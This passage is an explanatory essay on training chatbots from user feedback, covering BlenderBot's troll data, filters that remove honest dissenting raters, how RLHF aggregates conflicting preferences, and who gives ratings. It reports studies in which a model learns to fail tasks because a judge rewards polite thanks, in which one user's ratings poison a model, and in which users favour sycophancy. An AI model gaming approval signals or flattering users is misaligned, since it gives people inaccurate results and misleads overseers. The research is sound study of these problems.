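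A year later, Meta reported on an updated model, BlenderBot 3x, in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed 227,637 conversations from the website's first fifteen weeks. They called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, a threshold they admit is fairly arbitrary. By that standard, 26 percent of the conversations were adversarial. They put the share of adversarial participants at about 30 percent.

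Crowd workers then rated a sample of the messages. In ordinary conversations, they rated 75 percent of the users' messages and 86 percent of the bot's as good. In adversarial ones, the figures were 46 percent and 77 percent. They found 23 percent of users' messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4 percent of the bot's.

The bot was therefore better behaved than its users. When Xu and colleagues added all the users' messages to the training data of a smaller version, the share of its replies that their reward model rated as good fell from 83 to 79 percent. When they instead used the bot's own past replies, sorted into good and bad with the reward model, the share rose to 90 percent. The second result is partly circular, because they used the same reward model to sort the examples and score the results. The first is better evidence against copying users, although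 users' messages may also just be unsuitable as a bot's replies.

Publicity seems to have made the crowd more hostile. The few users Meta attracted with a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less adversarial. After news coverage and posts on social media, many people came to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive. A filter tuned on the first group might have been too lenient for the second.

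### How much the users' ratings helped

The website's users gave 94,428 usable thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward model trained on all of them judged replies correctly 80.7 percent of the time. Xu and colleagues then removed all the ratings of users whose ratings differed from the model's too often, which raised its accuracy to 82.0 percent. A reward model trained on about 23,000 labels from crowd workers reached 88.8 percent, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2 percent.

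On these figures, filtering out trolls helped much less than paying people to rate replies. But the test favoured the crowd workers, because other crowd workers had supplied the correct answers. It also included only replies on which all three of those workers agreed, which left out the cases where a user might reasonably have objected.

To train BlenderBot 3x, the researchers used the reward model and a new safety classifier to label the bot's past replies as good or bad. They left out the good examples from any user who had also produced unsafe ones. Three rounds of training then made the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely.

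| | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Replies crowd workers rated good | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Replies crowd workers found inappropriate | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Replies that got a thumbs up from users | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Replies that got a thumbs down from users | 1.63% | 1.40% |

The crowd workers saw replies only in conversations that had been harmless up to that point, so their ratings do not show how the new model handled trolls. The researchers tested that on the smaller version. Training on good and bad replies had made the model better to talk to but not safer. In the most hostile conversations, the safety classifier passed 64 percent of the original model's replies and only 60 percent of the retrained model's.

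The model became safer when the researchers taught it stock lines for such moments, which called the subject sensitive and suggested changing it. The classifier then passed more than 99 percent of its replies. At first the model also used these lines in harmless conversations, so the researchers added examples of when not to use them. Its good behaviour towards trolls therefore came mainly from lines that Meta's staff had written.

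### Filters and other safeguards since 2023

Later work at Meta relied less on finding the trolls. Han and colleagues trained a model on the hearts that users gave to Meta AI. They tried to filter out ratings that rewarded unsafe replies, but this helped only slightly. They left the hostile examples in and used a separate reward model, trained on experts' judgments of safety, to counteract them. This worked only partly. Both versions that gave weight to hearts scored lower for safety than the version that gave them none.

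*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's chatbot characters, describes tests of five user signals, including hearts and thumbs down. Only two were reliable enough to use: a thumbs up, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. Meta used these two to help select training examples and left using them directly as rewards to future research.

Positive feedback can also be a bad sign. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) measured the toxicity of users' messages in two public collections of conversations and found it slightly higher around positive feedback than in random messages. Some of those users may have been pleased that the model went along with something offensive.

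A large number of honest users doesn't necessarily outweigh a dishonest one, either. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that one ordinary user's ratings could shift a small model's answers for everyone, and that the number of bad ratings mattered more than their share of the data. The model's open-ended answers mostly did not shift. Counting only a few ratings from each account would reduce this risk without requiring users to agree with one another, although one person can open several accounts.

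Some researchers still want models that learn continuously. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues that a model that kept learning from its conversations would improve far more than one trained on a fixed collection, but its experiments used a fixed collection. Ju and colleagues had left open whether repeated rounds of training would compound mistakes or correct them.

### Polite users who teach the wrong thing

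Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens over many rounds of training. A small language model did 30 tasks a day, mostly shopping in a simulated online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The study covered 127 simulated runs, the longest lasting a year. No simulated user was a troll, but many runs still went badly.

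When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score on a shopping test rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week, and it stayed near that level in a year-long run. When the model judged its own attempts with help from the user's comments, its score reached about 52 in the first week, fell back to its starting level after two weeks, and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp then gave the judging to a separate model that read only the user's request and reaction. One version of this judge scored politeness as approval. When a shopper wanted a pair of loafers, the shopping model bought nothing, and the shopper left with "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave this the highest score, and the shopping model trained on the failed attempt that night. Three of the five runs with this judge collapsed after one to three such mistakes on the first night, and the shopping model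 mostly stopped buying anything.

An improved judge first asked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It counted polite complaints and thanks for a failed effort as success only 1 percent of the time, down from 16 percent. Four of the five runs with this judge scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of their lessons were failures. The judge accepted only about two attempts a day, which may have been too few, but Kongsilp did not establish the cause of the decline.

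The judge did worse in a customer service test where customers could not see whether the program had done what they asked. It interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted had failed. After 30 days, the larger of the two models tested completed 4 percent of its test tasks, down from 23 percent. The score also fell, to 13 percent, when the judge was given the true outcome, so part of the decline had another cause.

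These were very small models, and on the shopping site they mainly learned to complete a purchase. The simulated customers may have been more polite than real ones. But the customer service result does not depend on dishonesty or on the judge misunderstanding the customers. A filter for trolls would have kept those customers' ratings, because they were sincere and most of them would have agreed with each other.

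### Honest users who disagree

A filter that keeps only users who agree with the majority can remove someone who is right. Suppose users rate 100 messages. Ten are plainly abusive, twenty insult a minority in a way that most users don't notice, and seventy are harmless. Most users call only the ten abusive messages unsafe. A troll who calls everything safe agrees with the majority on 90 messages. A member of the minority who objects to all thirty abusive or insulting messages agrees with the majority on only 80. A filter that removes anyone below 85 percent agreement will keep the troll and remove the minority member.

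Whether such a filter has worked depends on what its makers count as correct:

| Study | What counted as correct | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Ju and colleagues, simulated users | Safe or unsafe labels from an earlier project | Crowd workers |
| Ju and colleagues, real messages | Whether a message was "a good response" | A majority of three crowd workers |
| Xu and colleagues, reward model | Whether a reply was good or bad | Three crowd workers who all agreed |
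| Kongsilp | Whether the task had succeeded | The designers of the tests |

In Ju and colleagues' simulation, helpers always gave the crowd workers' label, so anyone who disagreed was a troll by definition. The simulation contained no honest dissenters, so it can't show how many a filter would remove. The choice of crowd workers also matters, as Microsoft's choice of "desired" users for XiaoIce did, because the workers' judgment became the standard for everyone else's.

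The BlenderBot 3 data suggest that real users are harder to classify. Of 2,272 replies users had marked inappropriate, crowd workers rated 46 percent as good. Some of those users were probably trolling, but others may have noticed something the crowd workers missed. People who talked abusively could also rate honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowd workers approved of 81 percent of the replies users had liked, compared with 77 percent of those they had not rated. Discarding these people's ratings because of how they talk would lose some useful information.

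*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common methods for filtering out spammers on two sets of ratings. In both sets, the original researchers had already identified the spammers, using evidence such as failed attention checks. The first set was a survey of 207 online workers, 40 of them spammers. A filter that removed nobody would have been right about 81 percent of them, and none of the three methods did better. In the second set, which contained ratings of harmful language, two of the methods helped a little if they removed only the most suspicious 2 to 4 percent of raters. Beyond about 5 percent, every method moved the average rating away from what the honest raters had said.

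The filters failed partly because they were designed to catch spammers who answered at random. Most of the spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always chooses the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, and more often than an honest person with an unusual opinion does.

Disagreement need not come from carelessness either. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some raters had called hateful and others merely offensive, along with the words each rater had highlighted as the basis for their decision. The highlighted words overlapped about as much between raters who chose different labels as between raters who chose the same one. Those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same things but differed on how bad a post must be to count as hateful.

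It may be fairer to check whether each person's ratings are consistent with one another. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings express no real opinion, because people often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. This check would keep people who consistently disagree with the majority, but it would also keep a troll who calls everything safe.

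*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a method that learns whether to trust each rater, ignore them or reverse their ratings. If a troll reverses 80 percent of their labels, reversing all of them again makes 80 percent correct. But the method relies on most raters being reliable, and it could treat a dissenter worse than an ordinary filter would. If she objected to jokes that most people liked, reversing her ratings would turn her objections into votes for the jokes.

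*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) tries to separate dissent from spam by estimating a correct answer for each group of raters. In the paper's simulation, with 80 percent of raters in one group and 20 percent in another, standard methods recovered the larger group's opinions well but did worse on the smaller group's as the two groups' opinions diverged. The new method recovered both, though less accurately for the smaller group. But it needs to know which group each rater belongs to, and a chatbot company usually knows only which account gave a thumbs down.

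## What happens when users disagree

A company that removed every troll and kept every honest dissenter would still have to build one chatbot from conflicting ratings. A retrieval-based chatbot doesn't have to settle such conflicts. Cleverbot could say it believed in God in one reply and that it was an atheist in the next, because it was repeating what different people had typed. RLHF usually trains a single reward model on everyone's ratings, and that model gives each reply the same score regardless of who is asking.

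### One score for a divided crowd

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their father has died, and the chatbot can send one of three replies. Reply A offers religious comfort, B offers sympathy without mentioning religion, and C lists practical things to arrange. Fifty-five percent of users prefer A to B and B to C. The other 45 percent prefer B to C and C to A. The company shows raters two replies at a time, each pair equally often, and asks which is better. The table gives the share of raters who choose each reply over each of the others.

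| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, religious comfort | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B, sympathy | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C, practical list | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.225 |

B has the highest average, although most users prefer A to B. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks replies by these averages if it ignores who gave each rating. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited ratings and raters who see every pair equally often.

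Training on these ratings puts B's score about 0.53 above A's and A's about 0.99 above C's. A lead of 0.53 implies that 63 percent of raters prefer B to A, but only 45 percent do. The reward model makes this mistake because it gives each reply a single score, and B's score also has to fit the fact that everyone prefers B to C.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates B's lead. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to send each reply and β is 0.1, it ends up sending B more than 99 percent of the time. A chatbot that copied users' first choices would send A 55 percent of the time and B 45 percent.

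Copying isn't obviously fairer. About half the users would get their first choice, but a quarter would get their last, because the people who least want religious comfort would receive it more than half the time. If the chatbot always sent B, 45 percent would get their first choice and everyone else would get their second.

B's victory also depends on raters seeing C, which nobody ranks first. If the company had shown them only A and B, A would have won by 55 to 45. Whoever chooses the replies that raters see can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion.

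### Strong preferences and tactical votes

A comparison of two replies records which one someone prefers, but not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a government award for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

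For example, mentioning the grant might be worth −1 to 80 percent of users and +20 to the other 20 percent. Its average value would be +3.2, but a reply that mentions the grant would win only 20 percent of comparisons with one that doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank replies by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. The usual training does get the ranking right in some cases, such as when people's disagreements amount to random noise that is similar for every reply. The researchers also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

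The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example of the grieving users, those who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. If more than 35 percent of all users did so, B's average would fall below 0.55 and A would win. Someone who casually presses a thumbs up is unlikely to plan this, but an organised group might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, which is wider where people disagree. They tested it on ratings that Anthropic had collected under two instructions. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, but the reward model was not given the instruction behind each rating. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25 percent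 of these prompts. When the researchers judged each reply by the bottom of its range, one version of their model did so on only 13 percent, and it was nearly as good as the ordinary model at recognising helpful replies.

Such caution makes sense when some raters think a reply is dangerous. But it would also count against offering the grieving users religious comfort, which some people want most and others least. In politics, it would steer the chatbot away from any statement that a sizeable group dislikes.

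### Whose opinions the models express

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which compared language models' answers with American opinion surveys, found that a model trained on feedback could lose almost all of a crowd's disagreement. Text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. Even a group that mostly approved of Biden would have included more dissent. The paper concluded that such models tend to express only the dominant view of certain groups. The model is long obsolete, and later research doesn't point to one group whose opinions always win.

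*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven publicly available reward models, all from about 2023. Elle had them score the possible answers to survey questions, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' scores most closely matched the answers of people from the South with less formal education. The match was weaker for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views. The order of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Elle found no evidence that prompts could steer the models away from these biases.

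This doesn't necessarily mean the reward models had picked up Southern opinions. A reward model with no clear preference gives every answer a similar score, so it will look most like a group whose answers are evenly spread. Survey questions are also an unreliable way to measure a model's opinions. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) cites several studies in which the results depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

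Researchers at Meta mostly avoided this problem in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) by studying everyday requests, such as travel recommendations and help with writing. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 requests and chose among four replies to each. The researchers had written or selected three of these to express different values. In some sets, one reply was traditional or religious, one was secular, and one was in between. Other sets contrasted personal freedom with economic and physical security.

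People in every country varied widely, with the average near the middle. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and personal freedom, and only 41 percent of people had preferences within the range the models covered. The answers leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

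The 41 percent figure may overstate people's dissatisfaction, because the main analysis left out every case where someone chose the fourth reply in the set, an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers also used a language model to classify the replies, and it was right 80 to 91 percent of the time on replies whose values they already knew.

The models' similarity limits what raters can teach them. When Zhang and colleagues generated four replies to a request in the usual way, only about 15 percent of the sets of replies included one that favoured traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular replies can only choose the one they dislike least. In the example of the grieving users, raters could not have voted for reply A if the model had never written it.

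As a simple remedy, the researchers asked one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values", which raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60 percent. They then tried to train models towards particular values, using a language model in place of the raters. Models trained with ordinary sets of replies expressed those values little better than the originals did, but when the more varied sets were used, the trained models' replies beat the originals' about 70 to 90 percent of the time.

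### Who presses the buttons

Most users never rate anything. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 programmers who used a coding assistant inside Google in *Reading Between the Lines*. Over nine weeks, the programmers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. The ratings came from about 120 conversations, so at least two thirds of the programmers never rated a turn. Their ordinary messages contained more feedback. A language model detected satisfaction or frustration in about 8 percent of turns, and frustration was about seven times as common as satisfaction.

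Companies publish little about the people who give ratings. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three quarters were aged 18 to 34, and 63 percent were men. Before ChatGPT, 41 percent had used AI or data science tools for more than casual exploration. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs buttons.

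The researchers recruited partly through AI forums and warn that their sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users or the subset who give feedback. ChatGPT's users have also changed since then. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that early users were disproportionately male but that the gap had narrowed. Gizmodo reports from the same study that the share of users with typically masculine first names fell from about 80 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in June 2025.

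Chatbot users still tend to be young. According to Gizmodo, people aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages in the study, which excluded anyone under 18. In Britain, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that younger adults were more likely to use language models for all five kinds of activity it asked about. Better-educated people used them more for practical tasks but not for social ones. If people rate in proportion to how much they chat, young people's tastes will be overrepresented relative to their share of the population.

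Those tastes differ from older people's. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models, two at a time, in conversations on subjects they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

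Sharma and colleagues caution that the conversations people choose to rate also differ from Claude's general traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. They suggest that as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer of them to complain about, so conversations in which people are vulnerable or dependent may make up a growing share of the feedback.

### Panels, principles and personal models

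A company can pay a representative panel instead of relying on the users who choose to give feedback. Petrova and colleagues recruited people by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census figures. They work for Prolific, which has an interest in the method because it supplies participants for such research. Meta's researchers followed their survey with Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. They paid raters $28 to $90 an hour, but the part of the collection that balances age, sex and ethnicity covers only 2,215 people.

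A panel changes who votes, but training still combines the votes in the same way. If a perfectly representative panel split 55 to 45 over the three replies to grieving users, the reward model would still choose B. If a fifth of the panel needed the Pell Grant, the other four fifths would still outvote them. People may also be unable to judge some qualities from a short conversation. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants declared a tie 65 percent of the time on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10 percent when choosing an overall winner.

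Written principles can override the vote. They could require the college chatbot to mention grants to anyone who might qualify, or limit a chatbot's religious comfort to people who have mentioned their faith. The drawback is that the company usually both writes the principles and decides what they mean in awkward cases.

Cooper and Zafiroglu want the public to have more say than thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons allow. The buttons collect quick, private ratings of a chatbot's performance, and users can't discuss their reasons with one another or revise a rating later. Discussion among users could produce better rules, but it takes far more time than clicking a button. They also doubt that discussion would shift much power if users could discuss only what the model says, while the company alone decided what the model is for.

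Personalisation avoids the vote by fitting the chatbot to each user. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, do this without retraining the model. While a model writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers. The method records these numbers for the model's first answer in a conversation, and again for its answer after the user has asked for changes, such as a shorter text or a missing step. It subtracts the first list from the second and averages the differences over the user's past conversations:

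v = average of (numbers after feedback − numbers before feedback).

When the same user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of v to the model's numbers as the model writes. Averaging should largely cancel out changes that suited only one conversation and keep those the user requests repeatedly.

The researchers tested this with 40 simulated users, each based on a real person's LinkedIn profile. On new topics, a language model judging the answers preferred the adjusted ones. The best version raised the smaller model's Elo rating, a chess-style score, from 1,364 to 1,605. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about four in five comparisons.

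Much of the improvement may have come from changes that would have pleased almost anyone. In a check on five users, the smaller model scored only 32 to 72 points higher when adjusted with a user's own v than with somebody else's. The LinkedIn profiles also didn't show what kind of answers users like, so a language model guessed the simulated preferences from people's careers.

Perfect personalisation would give every grieving user the reply they wanted, religious or not. It would preserve the crowd's disagreements, as Cleverbot did, but each user would hear only the side they preferred. That is welcome when people differ in taste or faith, but harmful when a user is mistaken. Wang and colleagues warn that users may prefer sycophancy, unwarranted confidence or unsafe content, and that developers should not satisfy such preferences unconditionally. A developer could personalise only length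 and layout, but shortening an answer may still remove the sentence that tells the user they are wrong.
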